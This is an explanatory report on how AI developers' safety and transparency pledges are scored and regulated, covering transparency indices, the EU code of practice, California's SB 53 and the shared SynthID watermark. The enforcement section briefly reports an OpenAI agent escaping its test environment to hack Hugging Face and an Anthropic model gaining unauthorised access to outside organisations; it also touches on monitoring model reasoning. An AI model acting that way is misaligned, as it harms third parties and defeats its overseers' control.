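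Researchers would need scores from several dates to separate the effect of membership from the effect of selection. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, so researchers could score their documents as they stood in July 2023, May 2024 and December 2024, and do the same for companies that stayed outside, such as Nvidia and Cohere. If Amazon and Meta were already far ahead when they joined, selection is the better explanation. If they pulled ahead only afterwards, and mainly on subjects the Forum works on, membership probably helped. Marking would be a useful comparison because the Forum has no workstream on it. Two late joiners are a very small sample, however. Internal records showing that a company introduced a test because of a Forum brief would be stronger evidence, but only the companies have them.

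### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A broader index gives the same companies much less impressive results. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) scores developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. It doesn't check promises. It asks 100 yes-or-no questions about what a company tells the public: what went into a model, what the model can do and how people use it. Three editions have appeared:

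| Edition | Companies scored | Who compiled the information | Average | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Researchers | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The companies | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies, and researchers for the other six | 41 | 95 |

Amazon scored lowest in 2023, with 12. In 2025 xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14, and IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history.

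Scores rose in 2024 largely because companies submitted new reports. The questions stayed the same, but *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) asked companies to report on themselves, and 14 of the 19 it contacted did. On average, they published new information on 16.6 of the 100 indicators. Several, for instance, disclosed for the first time that they hadn't used human labour to create training data. Such disclosures are useful, but a company can gain points for them without changing its practices.

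The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) replaced 55 indicators, kept only nine unchanged and made some of the old ones stricter. Earlier editions gave a point for any clear description of a model's abilities, even one as vague as "text generation". The new edition required a list of the abilities the developer had specifically trained for. Only seven of the 23 companies contacted agreed to submit reports, half as many as the year before.

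Meta lost 29 points, OpenAI 14, Google 6 and Amazon 2. All four had submitted reports in both years, so tougher questions could explain their losses but missing reports can't. Mistral lost 37 points, probably in part because it had stopped submitting reports. Some companies became more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Transparency probably declined at several large companies, but the drop from 58 to 41 doesn't measure by how much.

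Wan and colleagues found that companies often published test results with too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't tell whether a model solved a problem or reproduced an answer from its training data. Only one of the 100 indicators covers marking, and it measures whether the developer discloses how to detect its model's output.

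The five Forum members in the 2025 transparency index all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that big companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little reason to be highly transparent. IBM had scored only 53% on the White House pledges. The two projects share authors and a method, so the difference in results comes mostly from the questions. Many of the index's questions cover training data and computing power, which the leading developers treat as trade secrets.

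Two narrower studies also show how much a developer's score depends on the questions. *Silent Updates* (2026) scored nine developers on whether they tell users when they change a model after release. The average was 44%, and OpenAI came first with 62%, although it had come second to last among the six companies that appeared in every edition of the transparency index. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) applied 24 of the index's requirements to what developers disclosed about pretraining, the main stage of training, in 41 releases or groups of releases. Models whose weights anyone can download met an average of only 5.2 of the 24 requirements, compared with 16.1 for fully open-source models.

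### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies on expert judgement instead of yes-or-no answers. The institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June for the July 2026 edition, from public documents and a company survey. Seven academics and policy experts then graded each company in six areas covering 37 indicators. Each reviewer decided how to weigh the evidence, and the institute averaged their grades.

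Anthropic ranked first in the 2026 AI Safety Index with a C+ (2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4), ahead of OpenAI with a C (2.28) and Google DeepMind with a C (2.01), according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral got an F. Since the previous edition, Meta had risen from sixth to fourth and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh.

All three leaders got their best grades for information sharing, a B+ for Anthropic and a B− for the other two. Each got a C+ for risk assessment, and none did better than a D+ for existential safety, meaning plans to keep control of very advanced AI. These companies are evidently better at publishing documents than at convincing experts that the measures described in them are adequate. The other six companies all failed on existential safety. In December, *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) had already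 reported poor grades in that area for three of them, Meta, DeepSeek and xAI.

The reviewers also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold. Some of these companies had made a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have built a durable replacement. The evidence for the retreat is fairly solid, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a safety framework.

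The grades themselves are harder to check than Wang and colleagues' 480 scores. The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so a reader can't work out why a company got a C and not a B. Several of the reviewers are prominent critics of the industry. But experts can notice when a document is vague or a threshold has no consequences, while a yes-or-no indicator may give full credit in both cases. eWeek points out that the grades do not certify how safely any particular model performs.

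### What the companies say in their defence

Seven companies declined to take part in the 2025 transparency index: 01.AI, Adobe, Apple, Baidu, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia. Wan and colleagues give some of the reasons without saying which company offered them. One company didn't consider itself an AI developer, and another was too busy to write a report. A third argued that this kind of transparency was unsuitable for companies that sell to other businesses, but the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, also sell to businesses.

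The researchers took some practical objections more seriously. A developer that rents its computers may not know how much energy they used, so it gets the point in the 2025 edition of the index if it says so and names the supplier that has the figures. The researchers also stopped asking for every source of training data and now ask for only the five largest.

The best objection to Wang and colleagues' scores is that, apart from public reporting, the pledges never required companies to publish anything. The researchers acknowledge this but argue that it is fair to judge the companies on what they disclose, because the companies made these promises very publicly and say they support transparency. That is a good reason to expect more disclosure, but a score of zero still isn't evidence that a company broke its promise.

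The researchers also rejected some companies' accounts of their own conduct. Meta said it had kept the promise to share information by publishing documents on its models' abilities and limits. The researchers counted those documents as public reporting, but for information sharing they required something that wasn't already public. Salesforce pointed to its programme of rewards for people who find security flaws, but hadn't specified that it covered the company's AI systems. When Transformer asked Meta why it didn't appear to test whether its models could copy themselves, a spokesperson replied that it didn't test for this specifically but did assess whether the models could carry out cyberattacks on their own. This was at best a partial answer, because the pledge names self-replication.

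### What published documents can show

Scores like these are useful for checking whether a document exists and which subjects it leaves out. Anyone can check the sources, and publicity sometimes gets companies to disclose more. AI21 Labs's score rose from 25 points in 2023 to 66 in 2025, even though the questions had become harder.

But researchers can miss information that companies have published. For the six companies that didn't submit reports in 2025, Wan and colleagues had an AI agent repeat the search. The agent found information the human team had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, while the team found information the agent had missed on eight. All 13 companies then saw their draft scores, and their corrections and new disclosures raised the average by almost ten points. Wang and colleagues don't describe giving companies a similar chance to reply, so some of their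 zeros may only mean that nobody found the right page.

Asking the companies directly can fill some of the gaps, though the answers are still the companies' own statements. MIT Technology Review did this a year after the pledges, and six of the seven original signatories answered. The Brennan Center for Justice (2025) collected public information, then wrote to signatories asking for a statement on their progress towards both the White House pledges and the Munich election accord.

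*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) examined what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI publish about whether people can spot misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. All three had released relevant results, but Anthropic defined and measured some of the concepts differently, which made the results hard to compare. The paper recommends repeating the audit with evaluators inside the companies or an independent body that has more access than the public.

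Wang and colleagues make three recommendations for future pledges. Each commitment should state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company has met it. Governments should tailor commitments to particular companies or to their role in the industry, as the White House did in 2024 when it gave Meta and Microsoft different duties in a set of pledges against sexual abuse imagery. The public should be able to verify the result, for example through regular progress reports. The researchers praise a web page on which Anthropic lists its promises next to what it has done about each, but add that such a page doesn't prove the actions are sufficient.

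The first and third recommendations would have made the watermarking pledge much easier to check. The White House could have asked each company that makes an image generator to watermark all its output by a fixed date, and to release a detector that finds the mark in, say, 95% of screenshots and wrongly flags fewer than one in 1,000 unmarked photographs. Anthropic and Palantir would then have had no score for watermarking, and outsiders could have tested the others without reading company documents.

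## Model reporting moves into codes and law, 2025 to 2026

By the time Wang and colleagues published their advice on writing better pledges, lawmakers were turning voluntary model reporting into a legal requirement. The EU's AI Act began to apply to developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2025, and California's SB 53 took effect five months later.

### Three documents under the EU code

The AI Act states developers' duties broadly, so the European Commission had independent experts write a code of practice that spells out the details. This code is separate from the one on marking content. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, it was published on 10 July 2025 in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

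The safety chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations has such risk. The experts who led the drafting expected the chapter to cover 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text. They also warned that hundreds of models could exceed the computing threshold within a few years.

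Signatories prepare three main documents about their models and how they test them:

| Document | Who may read it | When | What the company must publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model documentation form | The AI Office and national authorities on request; businesses that build on the model get part of it | Kept up to date from release | Nothing |
| Safety framework | The AI Office, unredacted | Within five business days of the company's final approval | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
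| Model report | The AI Office, with redactions only where national security law requires them | By release, or up to 15 business days later | A summary, on the same condition |

The AI Office, part of the Commission, enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The form covers facts such as how the company trained the model and how much energy that took. The framework is much like the ones companies promised in Seoul, but with fewer loopholes. In it, signatories must define measurable risk levels, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, and estimate when a future model will pass the highest level reached so far. They may proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. They write the criteria for "acceptable" themselves but must justify them to the AI Office.

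The public gets much less information. A company can remove sensitive commercial information from its summaries, and it doesn't have to publish one for a model that is no riskier than an earlier model that passed a full assessment. A company could also use the phrase "if and insofar as necessary" to argue that it doesn't need to publish a summary.

### Inside a model report

The model report resembles a system card written for a regulator. The company explains why the remaining risks are acceptable and what would make that reasoning fail. It also submits all relevant test results and describes how testers tried to bring out the model's full abilities. The Frontier Model Forum's public tier leaves out this description, so the AI Office can see it but readers of a system card often can't.

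For each relevant test, the company includes at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs. Five examples allow only a rough check. If a software fault spoiled 20% of the runs, they would include at least one spoiled run about 67% of the time, and if it spoiled 5%, about 23% of the time. The AI Office can ask for a larger sample, which the company also draws.

Signatories also have qualified outsiders test the model, unless it is similar to an earlier model shown to be safe or they search for suitable testers and find none. After release, they give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. The company normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. This is an improvement on private contracts that let a company veto the results.

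Serious incidents have their own deadlines. A signatory has two days to report serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property or the environment. Each period begins when the company learns that its model was involved.

### Who signed, and who refused

Kroet's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI and Mistral among the first 26 signatories. Anthropic also signed. *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), a newsletter briefing, counted 29 signatories in February 2026, but the Commission's list had 21 in September, plus xAI for one chapter. The list includes no reason for the drop. Signatories may withdraw at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

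The Commission offered lighter oversight to companies that sign the code, checking mainly whether they follow it. Companies that don't sign must show by other means that they comply with the law, for instance by comparing their measures with the code's point by point, and can expect more requests for information and for access to their models. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that observers also expected smaller fines for signatories.

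Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The code does go into more detail than the Act, which doesn't mention five random samples or a 30-day limit on delaying publication. But the code is voluntary, and Meta must still comply with the Act. Google signed, although it shared some of Meta's worries about slowing down AI in Europe.

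xAI signed only the safety chapter. It said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the code were harmful to innovation, and it called the copyright provisions overreach. xAI therefore agreed to give the AI Office its framework and model reports, but has to find another way to meet its transparency and copyright duties.

The US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Companies had an incentive to sign because refusing meant closer scrutiny, but a large American developer could refuse, as Meta did.

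### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gave companies a year before it could enforce these duties. Its powers began on 2 August 2026, and models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

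It used the first of these powers within weeks. On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said that some developers of the most advanced models, whom she didn't name, had received questions about how they prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds that more than 30 companies got questions about copyright. A company that ignores a request can expect a second one and then a fine.

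The requests followed two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In October Virkkunen said the AI Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), retelling a Euronews report, names OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients and says the Office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient. The requests Virkkunen described cover the same subjects as the August requests, so they may be the same ones.

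Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such cases. Most of a developer's duties apply to models it places on the EU market, and a model under test may not have reached the market yet. But signatories of the safety chapter also agree to manage risks during development. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats this as the first test of the rules. If the narrower reading prevails, the AI Office will have little authority over a model before release, when its developer knows least about it.

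The Hugging Face case also tested incident reporting. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the hack from a company blog post. Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU under the Act. Both can be true if OpenAI notified the EU after the post, but the public can't check, because companies send incident reports to the authorities, not the public.

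On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that providers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers began, while the code's drafters had called for a safety unit of 100 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In October the Commission was still drafting the procedure for fines. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, under the draft, any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year limit for imposing a fine, up to a maximum of ten years. The AI Office could therefore fine a company years after an early violation, but it is unlikely to do so quickly.

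### Marginal-risk clauses

Some safety frameworks contain a "marginal-risk" clause, under which a developer may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a riskier model. OpenAI's framework of April 2025, for example, allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the danger had changed, and it would announce the adjustment.

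The argument for these clauses is that a release should be judged only by the danger it adds. If anyone can already get help with a cyberattack from one company's model, a second company prevents little harm by holding back a similar one. It may also lose customers to the less careful firm, and with them the money and influence it could have used for safety.

That argument works for a single release but not for a series of them. Suppose each company accepts up to 10% more risk than the riskiest model already available. After seven releases that each go to the limit, the risk has almost doubled (1.1^7 ≈ 1.95). A second dangerous model can also add risk even when the first is already available. The two may refuse different requests, so an attacker who can try both has a better chance of getting an answer.

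A published marginal-risk clause can also serve as a warning to rivals that the company may retaliate if they drop their safeguards. But retaliating by releasing a dangerous model puts the public at risk, while retaliating by ending watermarking mainly takes some business from the rival. The company invoking the clause also has to judge whether its rival's model is unsafe, usually without seeing the rival's internal safeguards and with a commercial reason to assume they are weak.

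Marginal-risk clauses, which use a competitor's unsafe model as the reference, fit awkwardly with the EU code. The code lets a signatory skip some work by comparing a new model with an older one, but normally the older model must have passed a full assessment or predate the code, and the signatory must know it in detail. In practice, the older model is usually one of the signatory's own.

Signatories discussed the problem with the AI Office on 17 July 2026, at the fourth meeting of a taskforce that the Office chairs. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, the Office told them that companies could invoke such clauses only in exceptional circumstances, with appropriate evidence and procedural safeguards. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* gives much the same account. Neither specifies what evidence would be enough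 or which circumstances are exceptional. Because several developers release stronger models every few months, a company could claim exceptional circumstances for almost any launch.

The AI Office did not rule out the clauses. It could have told signatories that they were incompatible with the code, since a risk doesn't become acceptable because someone else took it. Still, a signatory would have trouble invoking a clause in secret, because its model report must justify the risks and explain how it decided to go ahead. The AI Office would see that explanation, though the public might not.

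### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes SB 53 as the first law on frontier AI safety in the United States. It applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its heaviest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

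These large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and update it every year, as the law firm ZwillGen (2025) notes. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why.

A developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A large developer's report must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outsiders took part in them. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models they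 use internally.

The same office receives reports of critical safety incidents (California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*). Developers have 15 days to report one, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer counts only if this materially raises catastrophic risk. The Office of Emergency Services might never hear of a hack that hurt nobody, like the one on Hugging Face. The EU code, by contrast, gives a signatory five days to report a serious cyberattack.

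Whistleblower protection may matter more than any of these documents. A developer can't punish employees responsible for managing critical risks for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the authorities. A large developer must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company and update them each month on its response. Someone who knows that a test went badly can therefore expose an incomplete report that looks fine from outside. The protection doesn't cover every employee, so an engineer who works on something else may see the same problem but be less protected.

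The attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million. BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, gives the same figure. No private person can sue over a missing or misleading report.

The Midas Project, a watchdog, alleged the first breach within six weeks. In February 2026 it accused OpenAI of breaking the law with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI had rated as a high cybersecurity risk. The group said that at that risk level OpenAI's framework required safeguards against the model acting against its developer's wishes, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, that the framework required these safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods, and that it was confident it had complied.

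Whoever is right, the dispute shows that under SB 53 a company that departs from its own safety framework may now be breaking the law, whereas in 2024 it risked some bad publicity. But each company still writes its own framework, so it can protect itself legally by using vaguer language next time, such as xAI's "may utilize".

### New York and the federal challenge

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that aligned it closely with California's SB 53. The act requires large developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report safety incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

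The Trump administration and many technology companies oppose state AI laws, arguing that developers shouldn't have to follow 50 different sets of rules. In 2025 Congress came close to blocking these laws for ten years, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't overturn a state law, so the administration still needs the courts or Congress to do that.

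The complaint that companies face 50 sets of state rules is weaker for model reporting than for most of AI law. Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states "in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, and New York largely followed it. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws on both the EU code and SB 53, which suggests that a company can satisfy both with a single document. A federal law with the same duties would be simpler still, but one that only cancelled the state laws would make reporting voluntary again for American developers at home.

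### One promise in three forms

The 2023 pledge, the EU code and SB 53 all call on a company to report its safety tests when it releases a model:

| | White House pledge | EU code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the report is due | No date | By release, with up to 15 business days' delay | By release |
| Who gets it | The public | The AI Office; the public may get a summary | The public |
| What it contains | Safety evaluations, minus results too dangerous to publish | All relevant results, methods and samples | Summaries of risk assessments and their results |
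| Who can notice a missing report | Anyone, but it is never late | The AI Office | Anyone |
| Who can notice an omitted result | Insiders | Insiders, outside evaluators, perhaps the AI Office | Insiders, outside evaluators |
| What can follow | Bad publicity | Questions, an inspection, restrictions or a fine | A lawsuit by the attorney general |

Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro 22 days after launch, which the pledge didn't clearly forbid. SB 53, had it been in force, would have required a report on launch day. Google might have invoked the law's exemption for access given mainly for evaluation, but opening the model to free users would have weakened that claim. A signatory of the EU code could have sent the AI Office an interim report at launch and the full one up to three weeks later. If it missed that deadline, outsiders wouldn't know unless the Office told them.

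Suppose the report arrives on time but leaves out a test in which the model gave real help with a biological weapon. Under both the pledge and SB 53, readers of the public report can't see the omission. In California, an employee who knows about the test can go to the attorney general, and a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk is a violation. In Europe, the AI Office can demand the test records or run its own evaluation, and insiders can also use its whistleblower channel. The AI Office is the most likely to find the missing result without a tip, but only if someone on its small staff thinks to check.

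A signatory that ignores the code does not automatically break the law, but it loses the easier route to showing compliance, and the Commission then has to establish that the company broke the Act itself. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion under the Act, compared with $1 million per violation under California's SB 53. If the authorities catch one omission in ten, the expected fine for leaving out a test is at most $150 million under the Act and $100,000 under SB 53. A delayed launch could easily cost such a company more than $100,000, so California depends heavily on employees who speak up and on companies that don't want to be seen breaking the law.

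## Rival developers adopt one watermark for images and audio, 2026

The EU and California gave model reporting legal force in 2025. Several rival developers then chose a common watermark shortly before the EU's duty to mark AI output took effect. On 19 May 2026, Google announced in *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited* that OpenAI, the voice-generation company ElevenLabs and the South Korean internet company Kakao were adopting Google's SynthID watermark. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID*, no major rival of Google had used SynthID in its output before.

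OpenAI had been slow to adopt a watermark. It signed the White House pledges in July 2023 and later announced an invisible watermark for images from DALL-E 3, but it still hadn't released one by October 2025, as Gowal, Bunel and colleagues noted in *SynthID-Image* (2025). The delay didn't break the pledge, because the signed metadata OpenAI had attached to its images since 2024 was enough to satisfy it.

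### What each company marks

The companies joined at different times, and their commitments vary a good deal:

| Company | What has the watermark | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Images, video and audio from its own AI tools | August 2023, at first only images for some cloud customers |
| Nvidia | Video from its Cosmos models | Early 2025 |
| OpenAI | Images from ChatGPT, Codex and its API; "supported" audio | 19 May 2026 for images, 31 July for audio |
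| ElevenLabs | Speech made by free users, with other audio to follow | Late June 2026 |
| Kakao | Google's announcement names no products | Announced on 19 May 2026 |
| Apple | Images from its Image Playground app, and photos edited with its AI tools | Announced on 8 June 2026 for release that autumn |

Nvidia at first used the watermark only on videos made with a preview service on its website, according to Google's May 2025 post *SynthID Detector*.

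ElevenLabs began using Google's SynthID watermark with its free users, as Sood (2026) reported in *As AI voices get harder to spot, ElevenLabs adopts Google’s SynthID*. In *Is my audio being watermarked right now?*, ElevenLabs promised to extend the watermark to paying customers, music, sound effects and dubbing during July, and said that nothing made before June 2026 has it. ElevenLabs also offers other companies' models on its site and generally doesn't watermark their output, so people can still get unmarked AI audio there even if the company keeps its promise.

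Apple worked with Google to build its new models (Apple, 2026), so Google's watermark was an obvious choice. Apple's promise to use SynthID began as an announcement, as did the labelling plan for which Wang and colleagues gave it a zero. After Google opened its detector to everyone in October, Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* still listed Apple as coming "soon".

### How the image watermark works

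SynthID's image watermark uses two neural networks that Google trains together. The encoder takes a finished picture and changes its pixels slightly. The decoder takes any picture and gives it a score, which should be high if the picture has the watermark and low if it doesn't.

During training, software makes random edits, such as crops or compression, to marked and unmarked pictures, and the decoder has to tell which is which. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the mistakes. Gowal and colleagues write the goal as:

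$$\min_{f,g}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(g(\tau(f(x))),+1)+\ell(g(\tau(x)),-1)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x,f(x))\le\epsilon$$

Here *x* is a picture, *f* is the encoder, *g* is the decoder and *τ* is a random edit. The first term is the penalty for missing a mark, and the second is the penalty for reporting one that isn't there. The condition keeps *d*, the visible difference between the original and the marked picture, below a limit *ε*. With a higher limit, the mark survives heavier edits, but people may begin to see it.

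The encoder can also hide a message in the picture. In SynthID-O, the version Google offers to partners, this message is 136 bits long. It can identify the company or model that made the picture, so several companies can share one watermarking system and still tell their output apart. A longer message is harder to recover after editing, so designers have to balance length, durability and invisibility.

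Google's SynthID encoder works on the finished picture, so it doesn't matter which model made it. Some other watermarks work inside the image generator. Google wanted one system for all its current and future models, and marking the finished picture also lets a rival add SynthID without rebuilding its generator.

After training, the company must choose the score at which the detector reports a watermark. Suppose the company runs the detector on 9,999 photographs without watermarks. Under the method Gowal and colleagues describe, a detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% reports a watermark only if no more than nine of those photographs score at least as high as the suspect picture. At a rate of 0.01%, none of them may score that high. The stricter rule causes fewer false alarms but misses more watermarked pictures, because heavy editing can lower their scores into the range of ordinary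 photographs.

Gowal and colleagues say that a company can also choose not to mark nearly uniform images, where a watermark is hard to hide. A tester should therefore use detailed pictures, because a plain blue square without a mark doesn't show that the company broke its promise.

### How well it works

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O against seven openly available watermarking models. They marked 10,000 photographs and applied 30 kinds of edit, including rotation, colour filters, compression and added text. For each model, they set the threshold to give an average false positive rate of 0.1% under the harshest edits. The detectors then found these shares of the marked pictures:

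| Edits | SynthID-O | Best of the other seven |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Random strength | 99.98% | 90.62% |
| Full strength | 99.72% | 83.37% |
| Several combined at full strength | 98.06% | 55.96% |

If a newsroom checked 1,000 pictures, 100 of them watermarked, SynthID-O would usually find all 100 watermarks and raise about one false alarm, based on its measured rates. TrustMark's standard detectors would raise at least 53 false alarms.

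Reading the hidden message is harder than finding the watermark. After several edits at full strength, the decoder recovered 89.46% of the message's bits, so about 14 of the 136 were wrong on average. With that many errors, a detector may find the watermark but be unable to tell which company added it, unless the message repeats enough information to correct them.

The researchers also asked people to look for visual flaws in 1,000 AI-generated images, with and without watermarks. SynthID-O added fewer visible flaws than any other model. StegaStamp, an older watermark that survived several types of edit as well as SynthID-O did, added the most.

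Google ran this comparison and chose the edits. It had also trained SynthID to survive a wide range of them, which probably gave it an advantage over models that other teams had trained for different conditions. Still, the large gap is good evidence that the watermark survives everyday handling. It is much weaker evidence that the watermark would survive a deliberate attack, which this comparison did not include.

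The public evidence on audio is more limited. Writing for ElevenLabs in *Detecting audio generated by ElevenLabs with SynthID*, Fletcher says the watermark is inaudible and survives compression, trimming and changes of speed. He reports a "high detection rate with a low false positive rate" in the company's tests, but gives neither figure.

### Where people can check

A shared watermark did not immediately give people a shared detector. In May 2026, heise online's *Finally uniform AI labeling?* complained that users had to upload content to several tools because many providers could read only their own marks. By October there were five main options:

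| Tool | Open to the public since | Whose watermarks it recognises | What it checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini app | November 2025 | Google | Images at first, then video and audio |
| Google Search and Chrome | May 2026 in Search, with Chrome to follow | Google | Images at first |
| OpenAI's verification page | May 2026 | OpenAI | Images, and audio since July |
| ElevenLabs' Audio Detector | June 2026 | ElevenLabs | Audio |
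| SynthID Detector | October 2026 | Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao | Images, video and audio |

*How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* (Kohli and Richardson, 2025) introduced the first of these checks, in Gemini, for Google's own content. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* later warned users that Gemini couldn't recognise other companies' output, even though some of those companies had started to use SynthID. Google DeepMind's current page still describes the checks in Gemini, Search and Chrome as tests for content made with Google AI. Since July, OpenAI has let other organisations build its checks into their own software.

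The SynthID Detector is the only one that covers several companies. Google had limited it to selected testers for more than a year before *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) announced on 7 October that anyone could use it. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that users have to sign in and can then upload files in 20 formats. The tool shows which segments of a video or audio file have a watermark, but for images it only reports whether there is one.

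ElevenLabs is missing from that list. In the summer, it told users that no other platform could detect its watermarks, although they used Google's SynthID technology. By August, it had replaced "SynthID" with "watermarking" on a help page. The new wording doesn't show whether the company changed its technology or only its description. Either way, a journalist checking a cloned voice can't rely on Google's Detector to recognise ElevenLabs audio.

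According to ElevenLabs' *Audio detector*, the company's own tool first looks for a watermark and, if it finds none, uses an older classifier that judges from the sound itself. Either method can produce a positive result, so a positive doesn't prove that ElevenLabs marked the clip. A tester could run the same clips through the older classifier, which is also available separately. If the Audio Detector recognises many clips that the classifier misses, those clips probably have watermarks.

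A chatbot can also misreport an accurate watermark reading. Lead Stories (2026), a fact-checking site, found that Gemini mixed up SynthID results for different files in the same chat. Google said on 16 July that it had fixed the fault, and Lead Stories' tests appeared to confirm this. Fact-checkers outside Google found the error because they could use the tool.

### What the results mean

A negative result doesn't show that a picture is real. An AI tool may have made the picture before adopting SynthID, heavy editing may have made the watermark too faint to detect, or the user may have chosen a detector that reads a different company's marks. OpenAI draws no firm conclusion when its page finds nothing, and Google's Detector FAQ also warns that AI may still have made or altered the file.

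Suppose that half of the pictures a newsroom receives come from AI and that 30% of those have a watermark its detector can read. If the detector is as accurate as SynthID-O was in Google's tests, a positive result raises the probability of AI involvement from 50% to 99.7%, while a negative result lowers it only to about 41%. The starting figures are invented, but a negative result will remain weaker evidence than a positive one as long as many AI pictures have no readable mark.

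Even a correct positive is easy to misread. Apple plans to watermark a genuine photograph if its owner uses AI to remove a stranger from the background or extend the frame. The Detector would correctly detect the use of AI, but the event in the picture may still have happened. Signed metadata can list the edits if it is still attached. Otherwise, someone has to compare the picture with other evidence.

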